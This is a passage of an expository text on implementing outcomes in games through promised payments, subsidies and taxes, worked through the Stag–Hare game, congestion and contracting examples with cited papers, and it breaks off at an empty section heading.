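Fast is now better for the first user in both columns, and Slow is better for the second user in both rows. The first user therefore takes the fast line and the second takes the slow one. Neither can claim the 10, because each promise pays only if the other user makes a choice that the other promise has made unattractive.

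### The price of a single target

Let the target be the pair (*z*₁, *z*₂). Write *G*ᵢ(*b*) for the most that player *i* could gain by abandoning *z*ᵢ when the other player chooses *b*:

*G*ᵢ(*b*) = maxₓ *u*ᵢ(*x*, *b*) − *u*ᵢ(*z*ᵢ, *b*).

This is never negative, because *x* can be *z*ᵢ itself. Monderer and Tennenholtz proved that, if each player has finitely many actions and at least two, the lowest possible cost is

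*k*(*z*) = *G*₁(*z*₂) + *G*₂(*z*₁),

the sum of the players' largest gains from deviating alone at the target.

No scheme can cost less. In a finite game, every dominated action has an undominated action that dominates it, so if *z*ᵢ is player *i*'s only undominated action, it must dominate all the others. It must therefore do at least as well as any other action when the other player, *j*, plays *z*ⱼ. Since the promises attached to the other actions can't be negative, the planner must promise player *i* at least *G*ᵢ(*z*ⱼ) at the target. Adding these minimum payments for the two players gives the formula.

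A scheme with exactly this cost also exists. The planner promises player *i* nothing for any action other than *z*ᵢ. For *z*ᵢ, the planner promises *G*ᵢ(*z*ⱼ) if the other player keeps to the target, and *G*ᵢ(*b*) + 1 if the other player chooses another action *b*. Then *z*ᵢ is at least as good as every alternative when the other player keeps to the target and strictly better otherwise, so it dominates them. The larger promises cost nothing when both players choose their target actions. The published proof bases these off-target promises on the gain at the target plus any positive amount, which can be too little. In the Stag–Hare game, the gain at Stag–Stag is 0, but the planner must promise at least 3 to a player who hunts stag alone.

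The formula implies that **a planner can implement a pair of actions at zero realised cost exactly when the pair is a Nash equilibrium.** Both terms in the formula are zero when neither player can gain by deviating alone, and otherwise at least one is positive. The realised cost is therefore zero for every pure equilibrium, including those that both players dislike and those that neither payoff dominance nor risk dominance would select.

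### The Stag–Hare game

Suppose the planner promises 4 to anyone who hunts stag alone.

| | Stag | Hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Stag** | 4, 4 | 4, 3 |
| **Hare** | 3, 4 | 3, 3 |

Each hunter now gets 4 from Stag and 3 from Hare whatever the other does, so Stag strictly dominates Hare. They both hunt stag, and the planner pays nothing. *Cost and Complexity of Harnessing Games with Payments* (Eidenbenz, Pignolet and colleagues, 2011) describes promises like this as a form of insurance. The hunters already wanted to hunt stag together, and the promise removes the risk that made them hesitate.

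The planner could also get both hunters to hunt hare, by promising slightly more than 1 to a hunter who hunts hare while the other hunts stag. In each direction, the promise must exceed the deviation loss at the equilibrium the planner wants to eliminate, which is 3 at Hare–Hare and 1 at Stag–Stag. Moving the hunters away from the risk-dominant equilibrium, Hare–Hare, therefore requires a larger promise, but the planner ends up paying nothing either way.

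A promise of exactly 3 to a lone stag hunter would make Stag weakly dominant, but Hare–Hare would still be an equilibrium. A planner who doesn't want to rely on hunters avoiding weakly dominated actions should offer a little more than 3.

### Targets that aren't equilibria

Now suppose the planner wants the first hunter to hunt stag and the second to hunt hare. The first hunter gets 0 and could get 3 by switching, while the second gets 3 and could get 4. The planner therefore has to promise them 3 and 1 for playing this outcome, and pays the full 4 whenever they do. Promises about other outcomes cannot replace these payments, because each hunter would switch even if certain that the other would not.

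At exactly this price, the game becomes:

| | Stag | Hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Stag** | 4, 4 | 3, 4 |
| **Hare** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

Stag is weakly dominant for the first hunter, and Hare is weakly dominant for the second. But Stag–Stag and Hare–Hare remain equilibria, so a planner who wants the target, Stag–Hare, to be the only equilibrium must pay slightly more than 4.

Eidenbenz and colleagues illustrate both kinds of target with a version of the Prisoner's Dilemma in which two of Al Capone's men can stay silent, testify against each other, or confess. If both stay silent, each serves one year. If one testifies and the other is silent, the first goes free and the second serves four years. If both testify, each serves three, and if either confesses, both serve four. Capone wants both to stay silent, but each man could save a year by testifying against a silent partner. Capone therefore promises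 each man money worth one year in prison if both stay silent, and money worth two years to a silent man whose partner testifies. The promises reduce the men's total sentence from six years, when both testify, to two. Capone pays them the equivalent of two years, so the gang gains two years overall.

The police want both men to confess, which is already an equilibrium, because a man whose partner confesses serves four years whatever he does. They offer two years off to a man who confesses while his partner testifies. If the partner stays silent, they offer the confessor freedom and a reward worth another year. Confessing becomes weakly dominant, both men confess, and the police give up nothing. The men serve eight years in total instead of six, so a promise can harm the people who receive it even when the planner gives up nothing.

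The police's scheme is more fragile than the one for the stag hunters. If one man confesses and the other stays silent, the silent man has no reason to confess, because he would serve four years either way. This outcome is therefore still an equilibrium, and it requires the police to free the other man and give him the reward. The scheme depends on each prisoner avoiding a weakly dominated action even when he expects his choice to make no difference. A small payment to each man when both confess would remove this dependence.

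Li, Zhang and Zardini (2026), in *Implementation-Based Incentive Design for Autonomous Mobility-on-Demand and Transit Systems*, apply the price formula to a city that wants a robotaxi company and a public transit operator to run their services in a way that benefits travellers as a whole. Neither operator would choose this plan on its own, so the city has to pay. The payment is the sum of each operator's largest gain from deviating while the other keeps to the plan. Computing each gain is a large optimization problem, because an operator's profit depends on congestion and on which service passengers choose. In a case study of Manhattan, Li and colleagues calculate upper and lower bounds on the payment. The city should use the upper bound, because an operator whose gain it underestimates will still profit from deviating.

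### Recommendations to the players

In the congestion example, the planner's promises give the first user 6 and the second only 4. In the mixed equilibrium, each user chooses Fast with probability 4/5 and expects the same payoff, but it is only 3.6 because they often collide. The planner usually can't implement this equilibrium by rewarding the right probabilities, because an observer sees only which line each user took. But a system administrator who can inspect the programs that make the choices can apply the price formula directly, and implementing the mixed equilibrium then costs nothing.

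Monderer and Tennenholtz solve the problem of unseen probabilities by having the planner randomise. The planner draws a pair of actions from an equilibrium, privately recommends to each player their action in the pair, and promises a large sum to anyone who follows the recommendation when the other player doesn't. Following is best if the other player follows, because the pair comes from an equilibrium, and the promised sum makes it best even if the other player doesn't. Both players therefore follow, so the planner pays nothing.

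The same method works for every correlated equilibrium, a concept that Robert Aumann introduced in 1974. In a correlated equilibrium, a mediator draws a pair of actions from a known distribution and tells each player only their own action. Each player does best by following the recommendation if the other does too. The recommendations can be correlated, so the planner can avoid collisions by tossing a coin to decide who gets the fast line, which gives each user an expected payoff of 5.

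Here, promising 5 to a user who follows instructions when the other doesn't is enough to make following the better choice whatever the other does. A user told to take the fast line gets 6 instead of 2 by following if the other follows, and 8 instead of 4 if the other doesn't. A user told to take the slow line gets 4 instead of 3 by following if the other follows, and 7 instead of 6 if the other doesn't.

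### When several outcomes are acceptable

A planner who would accept any of several outcomes can sometimes pay much less than it would cost to implement the cheapest one alone. Eidenbenz and colleagues give a two-player game in which each of four acceptable outcomes costs 11 to implement alone, but confining the players to the set of all four costs only 2.

This can happen in a simpler game. Two players each show heads, show tails or leave the table. If both stay, the first gets 10 if the coins match, the second gets 10 if they differ, and the loser gets nothing. Leaving always pays 1. To secure a particular outcome, such as both showing heads, the planner must pay 10, because the loser could gain 10 by switching. If the planner only wants both to stay, it is enough to promise 1 to a player who shows heads and loses, and a large sum to a player who shows heads when the other leaves. Showing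 heads then dominates leaving for both players, and when both stay the planner owes at most 1, because only one player can lose.

If leaving paid 0, the planner could keep both players at the table for free, even though no pair of coins is an equilibrium. Chen, Haydn and colleagues (2022) describe the general condition in *Game Implementation*. For each unwanted action, the player must have an acceptable action that does at least as well against every acceptable action of the others. The planner can then confine play to the acceptable set without promising a payment for any outcome in it. They call such a set a promise-Nash equilibrium, which is an ordinary Nash equilibrium when the set contains just one outcome.

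It is easy to check this condition for a given set. But a set that fails may contain a smaller one that passes, and a large game has too many subsets to check one by one. Monderer and Tennenholtz argued that finding the price of a set is NP-hard, which means that no algorithm can always do it in time polynomial in the size of the game unless P = NP. Their proof turned a logical formula into a two-player game and was meant to show that the planner could succeed with a budget of 2 exactly when some assignment of true and false to the variables made the formula true.

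Eidenbenz and colleagues found that this is wrong, because a budget of 2 is sometimes enough even when the logical formula can't be satisfied. The game has acceptable outcomes in which both players choose the action for the same variable. The first player gets 2 there and could get at most 3 by switching, while the second already gets 101, the highest payoff in the game. By the price formula for single outcomes, these outcomes therefore cost only 1, whether or not the logical formula can be satisfied. Eidenbenz and colleagues also showed that a fast algorithm from the original paper, for the variant in which every acceptable outcome must remain undominated, can return a scheme that costs 5 when one costing 3 exists.

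The proof was wrong, but its conclusion was correct. Deng, Tang and Zheng (2016), in *Complexity and Algorithms of K-implementation*, proved that the problem is NP-hard with six players, and with two players if a mixture of actions can count as dominating another action. Chen and colleagues then proved that it is NP-hard for two players under the original definition, even when the planner has a budget of zero, and that the variant with the faulty algorithm is also NP-hard for two players.

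The proof for the zero-budget case uses a puzzle about choosing three-element sets from a list so that they cover every element exactly once. In the corresponding game, the planner has to pick an acceptable action to dominate each unwanted one. Each pick may require a promise that is free only if certain other actions are eliminated, so the picks have to fit together as the sets do.

These results matter for a planner facing a large game with many acceptable outcomes. They make no practical difference in a two-by-two game, where the planner can check every possibility by hand, or when there is a single target in a game whose payoffs are listed, where the price formula gives the answer directly.

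### What the planner owes if something goes wrong

The planner pays nothing if the players behave as predicted, but remains liable for every promise if they do not. Suppose each hunter independently chooses Hare by mistake 5% of the time, despite the promise of 4. One hunter hunts stag alone with probability 2 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.095, so the planner's expected payment is 0.38 per hunt. This is small compared with the hunters' combined gain of 2 from moving from Hare–Hare to Stag–Stag. In the congestion example, the same error rate costs the planner 0.95 on average, and a single mistake costs 10, which is as much as both users together get from the lines when neither makes a mistake.

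Monderer and Tennenholtz acknowledge that failures could force the planner to pay sums it never expected to owe. The obvious remedy is to promise no more than necessary. In the congestion example, weak dominance requires promising only 1 to the first user and 4 to the second, instead of 10 to each.

Smaller promises also make collusion less attractive. Under the original promises, the users could both take the fast line and share a total of 16, including the planner's 10, instead of the 10 they get in total by using separate lines. With promises of 1 and 4, they could collect at most 8 by taking the same line. In the Stag–Hare game, collusion is profitable only if the promise is above 5, but any promise above 4 makes a stag hunter better off when the other hunts hare. A promise between 3 and 4 makes Stag strictly dominant while still leaving each hunter better off if the other hunts stag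 too.

Mistakes about payoffs can be more expensive than occasional slips. Suppose the planner doesn't know that a hare is worth 5 to the second hunter. The second hunter always hunts hare, the first hunts stag because of the promise, and the planner owes 4 every time. Without the promise, the first hunter would have caught a hare.

Private information can even make a target impossible to implement at any cost. Monderer and Tennenholtz describe a planner who wants a player to choose one action after one private signal and a different action after another. The planner sees the action but not the signal, so the same promises have to work in both cases. To make each action dominant when it is the right one, the promises would have to favour the first action over the second by at least 7 and also favour the second over the first by at least 1, which is impossible.

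### Contracts that can't mention the other player

These schemes also require the planner to verify what both players did, and many real contracts can't depend on that. An employer may see that a project failed without knowing which of two workers caused the failure. A supplier may refuse to let a rival's contract depend on its confidential records. A court may be unable to establish what someone who never signed the contract did. Li and colleagues can reasonably assume that their city can verify what both operators did, because the city can write measurable service commitments into its agreements with them and pay only after checking whether they were met. Cities already have contracts that tie a transit operator's pay to the service it delivers.

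In the Stag–Hare game, suppose the planner sees only what each hunter brings home and promises 3.5 to anyone who brings home nothing. A hunter can then collect the money by staying in bed. If one hunter stays in bed, the other gets 3.5 from hunting stag alone, 3.5 from staying in bed too, and 3 from hunting hare. Both staying in bed is therefore an equilibrium, and it costs the planner 7. The insurance worked for free only because the planner could tell a hunter who had hunted stag alone from one who had stayed in bed.

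*Contracting against a Non-contractible Outsider* (2025) studies a related problem, in which a principal wants to guarantee a single outcome but can't make payments depend on what an outsider does. It concludes that regulating competition between firms tends to require more complicated contracts when the regulator can't contract with one of them. In the Stag–Hare game, the contract can stay simple but becomes expensive. A planner who can verify only the choice of the hunter being paid has to pay for Stag whatever the other hunter chose. To make Stag strictly dominant for both hunters, the planner then has to pay each of them more than 3, or more than 6 in total, even when both choose Stag.

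## Subsidies and taxes on each player's own action

Paying both hunters more than 3 is wasteful, because the second will hunt stag without payment once it is certain that the first will. In the cheaper approach, which economists call divide and conquer, the planner pays one player enough to choose the desired action whatever the other does, and pays the second only enough to choose it when the first does.

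### Divide and conquer

Segal (2003), in *Coordination and discrimination in contracting with externalities*, studied a principal who makes a separate contract with each of several agents, when each agent's trade affects the others. As Chan (2025) explains in *Weight-ranked divide-and-conquer contracts*, Segal proved that if agents are keener to trade the more the others do, the principal must win them over one after another to leave only one equilibrium.

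In a two-agent example from *Contracting for Coordination* (Halac, 2024), acting costs an agent 1 if the other agent also acts and 2 if not, and staying out costs nothing.

| | Act | Stay out |
|---|---|---|
| **Act** | −1, −1 | −2, 0 |
| **Stay out** | 0, −2 | 0, 0 |

A payment of 1 to each agent for acting makes joint action an equilibrium. But an agent who expects the other to stay out would still lose 1 by acting, so both staying out is an equilibrium too. To eliminate it, the planner must pay one of them 2, which covers the cost of acting alone. The other can then rely on company and needs only 1. The total rises from 2 to 3, and the extra 1 is the price of certainty. (These amounts leave some agents exactly indifferent, so the planner has to add a tiny sum to each. The costs below leave out these tiny sums.)

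No cheaper scheme guarantees that both agents act. Both staying out is an equilibrium unless at least one agent is willing to act alone, which takes a payment of 2. That agent acting alone is then an equilibrium unless the other wants to join, which takes a payment of 1. Halac extends the argument to any number of agents. The planner ranks them and pays each just enough to act if everyone earlier in the ranking acts and everyone later stays out. Any scheme that guarantees joint action costs at least as much as the payments based on one of these rankings.

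### The price of Stag–Stag

Let *s*₁ and *s*₂ be the subsidies that the two hunters receive for choosing Stag. A negative subsidy is a fee, like the price of a stag-hunting licence. A subsidy raises a hunter's deviation loss at Stag–Stag from 1 to 1 + *s*ᵢ and lowers it at Hare–Hare from 3 to 3 − *s*ᵢ. Stag–Stag is risk dominant if

(1 + *s*₁)(1 + *s*₂) > (3 − *s*₁)(3 − *s*₂).

The term *s*₁*s*₂ appears on both sides and cancels, leaving

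*s*₁ + *s*₂ > 2.

Any split totalling 2 brings the hunters to the tipping point, whether it is 1 each or 2 and 0, because each unit of money lowers the recipient's required confidence by 1/4 and risk dominance depends only on the sum of the two hunters' requirements. The only restriction is that neither hunter can pay a fee above 1, because they would then prefer hare even with a willing partner.

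Unique implementation costs 3 if the planner can only pay subsidies, but 2 if the planner can also charge fees. The planner pays the first hunter 3, so the first hunts stag regardless of what the second does. The second hunter then gains 1 by hunting stag instead of hare, and the planner can charge a fee for that gain. The net cost of 2 equals the cost of making stag hunting risk dominant.

| What the planner relies on | Net cost with fees | Net cost without fees |
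|---|---|---|
| Hunters follow payoff dominance | −2 | 0 |
| Hunters follow risk dominance | 2 | 2 |
| Stag–Stag is the only equilibrium | 2 | 3 |
| Stag is dominant for both hunters | 6 | 6 |

The negative entry means the planner makes money. Hunters who follow payoff dominance would choose Stag–Stag even after paying almost 1 each for a licence, since they would still end up with slightly more than 3.

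### Taxing Hare instead

A tax on Hare has the same effect on incentives as an equal subsidy on Stag, so taxes totalling more than 2 make Stag–Stag risk dominant, and a tax of more than 3 on one hunter makes it the only equilibrium. When the tax works, both hunt stag and nobody pays it. Like a promise to compensate a lone stag hunter, it then costs the planner nothing, but it requires the planner to verify only the taxed hunter's own choice.

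However, the planner needs authority over people who want no part in the scheme. Contract theory usually rules this out. In *Contracting with Heterogeneous Externalities* (Bernstein and Winter, 2010), the principal can pay or charge those who take part but cannot punish those who stay away, and Chan fixes the payment for refusing at zero. Without such a limit, the planner could take money from the hunters as well as coordinate them. Suppose each hunter owes 10 for hunting hare and 5 for hunting stag. Stag is now dominant, and each hunter ends up with −1 while the planner collects 10 in total.

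Taxes and subsidies also differ when the hunters don't respond, because only a tax leaves them worse off. With a subsidy slightly above 1 for each, hunters who both stick to hare keep their 3 and the planner pays nothing. With a tax of the same size, they are left with less than 2 each and the planner collects more than 2 in total. A planner who cares about the hunters' welfare should therefore be more confident of the selection rule before using a tax than before using a subsidy.

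### Which hunter to pay

The hunters have been identical so far, so it made no difference who received the money. Suppose now that the second hunter can bring down a smaller deer alone and gets 2, instead of 0, from hunting stag without a partner. The first hunter's required confidence is still (3 − *s*₁)/4, but the second's is (1 − *s*₂)/2. Stag–Stag is risk dominant when these add up to less than 1, which simplifies to

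*s*₁ + 2*s*₂ > 1.

The two equilibria tie when the first hunter alone receives a subsidy of exactly 1, or the second alone receives 1/2. Money paid to the second hunter has twice the effect because their choice depends less on their partner's. Their weight in the weighted potential is 2, compared with 4 for the first hunter.

The weights also determine which hunter the planner should subsidize first in a divide-and-conquer scheme. If the planner starts with the second hunter, a subsidy of 1 makes Stag as good as Hare for them whatever the first hunter does. The planner can then recover that 1 as a fee from the first hunter, so the net cost is zero. In the opposite order, the planner pays the first hunter 3 and charges the second 1, for a net cost of 2.

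The gap between these costs always equals the difference between the players' weights, here 4 − 2. Let *n*ᵢ be the payment player *i* needs to hunt stag when the other hunts hare, and *m*ᵢ the payment they need when the other hunts stag. Starting with player 1 costs *n*₁ + *m*₂, and starting with player 2 costs *n*₂ + *m*₁. The difference is (*n*₁ − *m*₁) − (*n*₂ − *m*₂), where each bracket is a player's weight, so it costs less to start with the player who has the lower weight.

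Bernstein and Winter reach the same conclusion for participation decisions. Two agents each have an outside option worth *c*, and each benefits if the other takes part. The planner has to pay one agent the full *c* but can pay the other *c* minus that agent's benefit from the first one's participation. The planner saves the most by giving the full payment to the agent who benefits less from the other. They cite a study of American shopping malls by Gould and colleagues, in which large anchor stores took up more than 58% of the leasable space and paid only 10% of the rent. Anchor stores draw customers to the small shops, which benefit the anchors much less. The same data, on more than 2,500 stores, show no sign of contracts that depend on whether other stores take part, so it is realistic here to limit the planner to payments for a player's own action.

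They also find that the planner gains when the benefits are unequal. In the original example, each hunter is better off by 4 when a partner joins them in hunting stag. If those benefits were 5 and 3 instead, the planner could pay the second hunter 3 and charge the first 2. The net cost would fall from 2 to 1, even though the total benefit of hunting together would be the same.

This way of choosing whom to pay can be counterintuitive. Chan applies it to an employer who rewards workers for staying out of a union whose bargaining power benefits every worker. The cheapest plan starts with workers who gain little from the union or who earn low wages. A worker's importance to the union's strength doesn't affect the ranking. In Chan's model of networks, starting with the best-connected agent doesn't help either, because a well-connected agent both gives benefits to many neighbours and receives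 benefits from them, and the two effects cancel out in the ranking.

### One scheme for many selection rules

The planner often doesn't know which selection rule the players will follow, but Chan's main theorem shows that this may not matter. Contracts that divide and conquer in order of increasing weight are optimal for every selection rule at least as pessimistic for the planner as potential maximisation. Potential maximisation picks the actions with the highest potential, and it coincides with risk dominance in two-by-two games. One rule is at least as pessimistic as another if the planner never does better under it, whatever payments are offered. The theorem also covers beliefs that allow the players to miscoordinate, provided they play only actions that rational players could justify.

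With two players, the only condition on their payoffs is that the game has a weighted potential. The original Stag–Hare game illustrates the three steps of the proof.

1. Find the cheapest payments under potential maximisation. With subsidies, the exact potential is 1 + *s*₁ + *s*₂ at Stag–Stag, 3 at Hare–Hare, and *s*₁ or *s*₂ when only that hunter chooses Stag. Stag–Stag has the highest potential if *s*₁ + *s*₂ is at least 2 and neither subsidy is below −1. The lowest possible cost is therefore 2.
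2. Check that divide and conquer achieves this cost. Paying 3 to one hunter and charging the other 1 costs 2 in total. It makes Stag dominant for one hunter and then the best response for the other, so it works whatever selection rule the hunters follow.
3. Compare the more pessimistic rules. By definition, the planner can't do better under any of them than under potential maximisation. Since divide and conquer does equally well under all of them, it must be optimal for all of them.

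A subsidy of 1 to each hunter has the same net cost as payments of 3 and −1, but it leaves Hare–Hare as an equilibrium, so it relies on risk dominance for a result that the other payments guarantee. A planner who can charge fees therefore saves nothing by relying on risk dominance. When the weights differ, even a planner who is sure that the hunters will play the risk-dominant equilibrium has a reason to divide and conquer. For the hunters with weights of 4 and 2, the cheapest way to satisfy *s*₁ + 2*s*₂ ≥ 1 is the divide-and-conquer scheme, which charges the first hunter the maximum fee of 1 and pays the second 1.

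The theorem holds only if the planner can charge for Stag. Without fees, risk dominance costs at least 2, and only splits between (2, 0) and (0, 2) achieve it at that cost. None of these gives either hunter the 3 needed to hunt stag alone, so certainty costs 1 more. With unequal hunters, risk dominance costs 1/2 without fees and certainty costs 1. Planners often can't charge fees in practice, because workers may have no money to pay them and may be free to walk away.

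Banning fees makes no difference when the follower needs a positive payment. In Halac's example, the required confidence is 2 − *s*ᵢ, so joint action becomes risk dominant when the payments total more than 3. The divide-and-conquer payments of 2 and 1 also total 3, and neither is a fee.

The result also fails for optimistic planners. A planner who correctly believes that the hunters follow payoff dominance could earn 2 from licences, so paying out a net 2 instead would leave the planner 4 worse off. The theorem also doesn't cover a planner who thinks the hunters might follow either payoff dominance or risk dominance, because that belief is more optimistic than potential maximisation for some payments. Chan constructs a game in which divide and conquer is suboptimal under every equilibrium selection rule that isn't at least as pessimistic as potential maximisation, so the theorem can't be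 extended to such rules without further assumptions.

### Unequal pay for identical players

The two hunters in the original game are identical, make the same choice and contribute equally to the hunt, but after the payments of 3 and −1, one ends up with 7 and the other with 3. The planner has no reason to favour either and could choose between them by tossing a coin. The inequality arises because Stag–Stag must be the only equilibrium. This requires at least one hunter to be willing to choose Stag even if the other chooses Hare, but paying the second hunter to do the same is unnecessary.

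A planner who insists on certainty must spend more to treat the players equally. Equal payments have to be 3 each, for a total of 6, and in Halac's example they cost 4 instead of 3. Segal found that requiring a principal to offer every agent the same contract reduces total trade if agents are more willing to trade when others do, and has little or no effect if they are less willing. In the original game, a planner who trusts risk dominance can pay each player 1, which costs no more than any other split.

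Winter (2003), in *Incentives and Discrimination*, shows that the problem also arises inside teams, where the employer may not see who worked. Each worker's effort raises the chance that a joint project succeeds, and the employer can pay bonuses only if the project succeeds. Winter proves that identical workers may need different rewards, and that no two workers can get the same reward exactly when the technology has increasing returns to scale, meaning each extra worker's effort adds more than the last. Very small differences between workers can also lead to large differences in pay.

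Halac, Lipnowski and Rappoport (2020), in *Rank Uncertainty in Organizations*, work through a version with two workers. A worker who makes an effort completes their task for certain, and one who shirks completes it with probability *p*. The project needs both tasks. If effort costs *c* and the other worker is certain to work, a bonus *b* is enough when

*b* − *c* ≥ *pb*, or *b* ≥ *c*/(1 − *p*).

If the other worker shirks, the project can succeed only if that worker's task gets done by luck, so the bonus must satisfy

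*pb* − *c* ≥ *p*²*b*, or *b* ≥ *c*/(*p*(1 − *p*)).

With *c* = 200 and *p* = 1/3, the two bonuses are 300 and 900. Paying each worker 300 makes joint effort an equilibrium, at a total cost of 600. Making it the only equilibrium requires paying one worker 300 and the other 900 for the same work, at a total cost of 1,200.

When payments depend on success, the best order can also differ from Chan's. Halac describes a firm that raises money from two investors, one with 1 unit of capital and the other with 2. The project's chance of success is the amount invested divided by 3, and a safe asset returns 10%. If only the larger investor invests, the project succeeds with probability 2/3, so the firm must promise that investor a return of 15% on success. The smaller investor then expects full funding and accepts 10%, for a total return of 0.4. In the opposite order, the smaller investor needs 30%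 and the larger 10%, for a total of 0.5. Large investors therefore get better terms, whereas in Chan's model an investor's capital doesn't affect the ranking. Chan attributes the difference mainly to the firm's budget. Halac's firm can pay only out of a successful project, while Chan's planner can make payments that don't depend on what anyone else does.

### Secret offers

Winter's result assumes that each worker can see what the other has been offered. Halac and colleagues show that an employer who makes offers privately can pay identical workers almost the same and also spend less.

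In the example with *c* = 200 and *p* = 1/3, a worker who thinks the other will work with probability *q* needs a bonus of 900/(1 + 2*q*). This is 900 when *q* is 0, 450 when *q* is 1/2, and 300 when *q* is 1. Raising *q* from 0 to 1/2 therefore saves the employer 450, while lowering it from 1 to 1/2 costs only 150. The employer would like each worker to believe the other will work with probability 1/2, but has to create that belief without allowing an equilibrium in which both shirk.

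The employer can secretly draw a whole number from 1 to *m*, give it to one worker chosen at random, and give the next number up to the other. Each worker sees only their own number and bonus, but both know how the scheme works.

- A worker with number 1 gets 900, and so works whatever the other does.
- A worker with number 2 thinks there is an even chance that the other has number 1 and is certain to work. A bonus of 450 is therefore enough.
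- A worker with number 3 thinks there is an even chance that the other has number 2 and will work for the reason just given, so 450 is enough again. The same reasoning continues up to number *m*.
- A worker with number *m* + 1 knows that the other has number *m* and will work, so 300 is enough.

The expected total is 900 + 300/*m*. With *m* = 1 there is no uncertainty and the total is 1,200, as with public offers. It falls to 1,050 with *m* = 2 and 930 with *m* = 10. As *m* grows, both workers almost always get 450. Halac and colleagues prove that no scheme of this kind can bring the expected total below the limit of 900, and that unequal pay for identical workers is then strictly worse for the employer.

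The same numbering also helps in the Stag–Hare game when the planner can't charge fees. A hunter who thinks the other will hunt stag with probability *q* needs a payment of 3 − 4*q*, or nothing if that is negative. The planner can pay 3 to a hunter with number 1, nothing to one with number *m* + 1, and 1 to everyone in between. The expected total is 2 + 1/*m*, so keeping the numbers secret lowers the cost of guaranteeing that both hunt stag from 3 to just over 2 when *m* is large. Secrecy saves nothing if the planner can charge fees, because the required payment is then linear in *q*. Two hunters with *q* = 1/2 need 1 each, which costs the planner the same as paying one hunter 3 and charging the other 1.

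The main weakness is that if workers can choose to prove to each other what they have been offered, the employer pays at least as much as it would with public offers, as Halac and colleagues show. They suggest this as one reason why firms discourage employees from discussing their pay. The result also complicates the case for pay transparency, since a rule that makes contracts public could give an employer a reason to pay identical workers differently. *Addressing Strategic Uncertainty with Incentives and Information* (Halac, Lipnowski and Rappoport, 2022) extends the method to a principal who also decides what each agent learns about the underlying state of the world.

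### Letting a player turn down a better deal

Yuan (2026), in *Costless Coordination through Public Contracting*, offers a way to keep the contracts both public and equal. Before the work starts, the first of two workers publicly chooses between two contracts. If the worker chooses "collaborate", each worker gets a bonus of 303 on success. If the worker chooses "monopolize", they get 906 on success and the other gets nothing. Both then decide privately whether to work. The effort cost and the value of *p* are the same as before. The first worker's payoffs, rounded to the nearest whole number, are:

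| First worker's plan | If the second would work after "collaborate" | If the second would shirk after "collaborate" |
|---|---|---|
| Collaborate and work | 103 | −99 |
| Collaborate and shirk | 101 | 34 |
| Monopolize and work | 102 | 102 |

The second worker always shirks after "monopolize" because there is no bonus to earn. The first worker can therefore get 102 for certain by monopolizing and working, which is more than collaborating and shirking would give, whatever the second worker does. So if the first worker chooses "collaborate", the second can infer that the first intends to work, and should work too. Knowing this, the first worker chooses "collaborate" and gets 103. The employer pays 606, and can bring this as close to 600 as it likes by narrowing the gaps between the payoffs.

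The choice is informative because it costs something, unlike the message "I will play B" in Aumann's game. A worker who planned to shirk would do better to choose the other contract. Game theorists call this inference forward induction, because the second worker uses the first worker's earlier choice to predict a later one.

Yuan's mechanism costs less because it assumes more about how people reason. The bonuses of 900 and 300 work as long as one worker recognises a dominant action and the other expects this. Yuan's workers must reason about a contract that nobody chooses, and must trust each other to have noticed a difference of 1 between two payoffs. There is also still an equilibrium in which the first worker monopolizes because both would shirk after "collaborate". It meets the usual requirement for games played in stages, that the players' plans form an equilibrium from every point onwards.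 Yuan rules it out by repeatedly removing weakly dominated strategies, so the saving depends on whether real workers reason this way. The employer could make the inference more obvious by widening the gaps between payoffs, but would have to pay higher bonuses.

Yuan notes that the rejected option only has to be worth more than shirking and less than successful joint effort, so it needn't be a monopoly. In the Stag–Hare game, the planner could publicly offer the first hunter 3.5 to go home. A hunter who refuses can't be planning to hunt hare for 3, so the second hunter should choose Stag. Expecting this, the first should refuse the offer, choose Stag and get 4. If both reason this way, the planner pays nothing. But if the first hunter fears that the second won't draw this inference, the first will take the money, and the planner will have spent 3.5 and lost a stag hunter.

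### When the planner can reach only one player

Sometimes the planner can contract with only one of the players. A government, for example, can subsidise a domestic firm but not its foreign rival. With only one hunter under contract, the planner can still make Stag–Stag the only equilibrium by paying that hunter 3, because the other will then choose Stag too. But it can't charge the other hunter the fee of 1, so the net cost is 3 instead of 2. Which hunter the planner can contract with matters more when the hunters are unequal. With weights of 4 and 2, it would pay 1 if it could contract only with the second hunter and 3 if it could contract only with the first.

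*Contracting against Non-contractible Outsider* (Li 2025) analyses the problem when players choose from a range of actions. Bad equilibria can then arise even between competitors, who each want to do less when the other does more. If the planner can contract with both players, payments just large enough to make the target an equilibrium also make it the only one. But if the planner can contract with only one, that player's actions can reinforce themselves through the response of the other player, the outsider. For example, when a domestic firm under contract expands, its foreign rival cuts back, which raises the price and makes expansion more attractive. If the domestic firm expects its rival not to cut back, however, it may not expand.

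In Li's example, the profit per unit is 1 − *a* − *r*, where *a* is domestic output and *r* is foreign output. Without a subsidy, each firm produces 1/3. Suppose the government wants the domestic firm to produce 1/2, in which case the foreign firm would respond by producing 1/4.

- If the domestic firm could count on that response, a subsidy of 1/64 for producing 1/2 would be enough. But both firms producing 1/3 would still be an equilibrium.
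- To eliminate that equilibrium with a single offer, the government has to make 1/2 attractive even when the rival produces 1/3, which takes 1/36.
- Li's optimal contract also offers smaller subsidies for every output between 1/3 and 1/2. Each is just large enough that, if the rival expected that output, the domestic firm would want to produce a little more. The subsidy for producing 1/2 is then only 1/48.

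The domestic firm never uses the intermediate offers, but they lower the government's bill by a quarter compared with a single offer. They work like divide and conquer applied to one firm's successive output levels. At each step, the government pays only for the next increase, given the foreign response it has already secured.

Li also shows that the cheapest contract is safe on its own when the outsider's response to the target action gives the contracted player no more incentive to take higher actions than the outsider's response to the outside option would. For example, the more a polluting firm produces, the more environmental activists boycott it, and the less it gains from producing more. Expecting a smaller boycott would make the firm keener to produce, so that expectation can't keep its output low, and the government doesn't have to pay extra to prevent this.

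## Subsidies when players are unsure of the payoffs

A planner who can't charge fees must pay 3 to make Stag–Stag the only equilibrium, but only 2 to make it risk dominant. This gap depends on both hunters knowing exactly what a hare is worth, knowing that the other knows it, and so on. If each hunter instead sees the payoffs with a small private error, there can be a single equilibrium, in which the hunters almost always choose the risk-dominant actions. Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme introduced this approach in *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection* (1993). A global game is one in which the players must consider a range of possible payoffs, including some they are nearly sure don't apply.

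### From two equilibria to one cut-off

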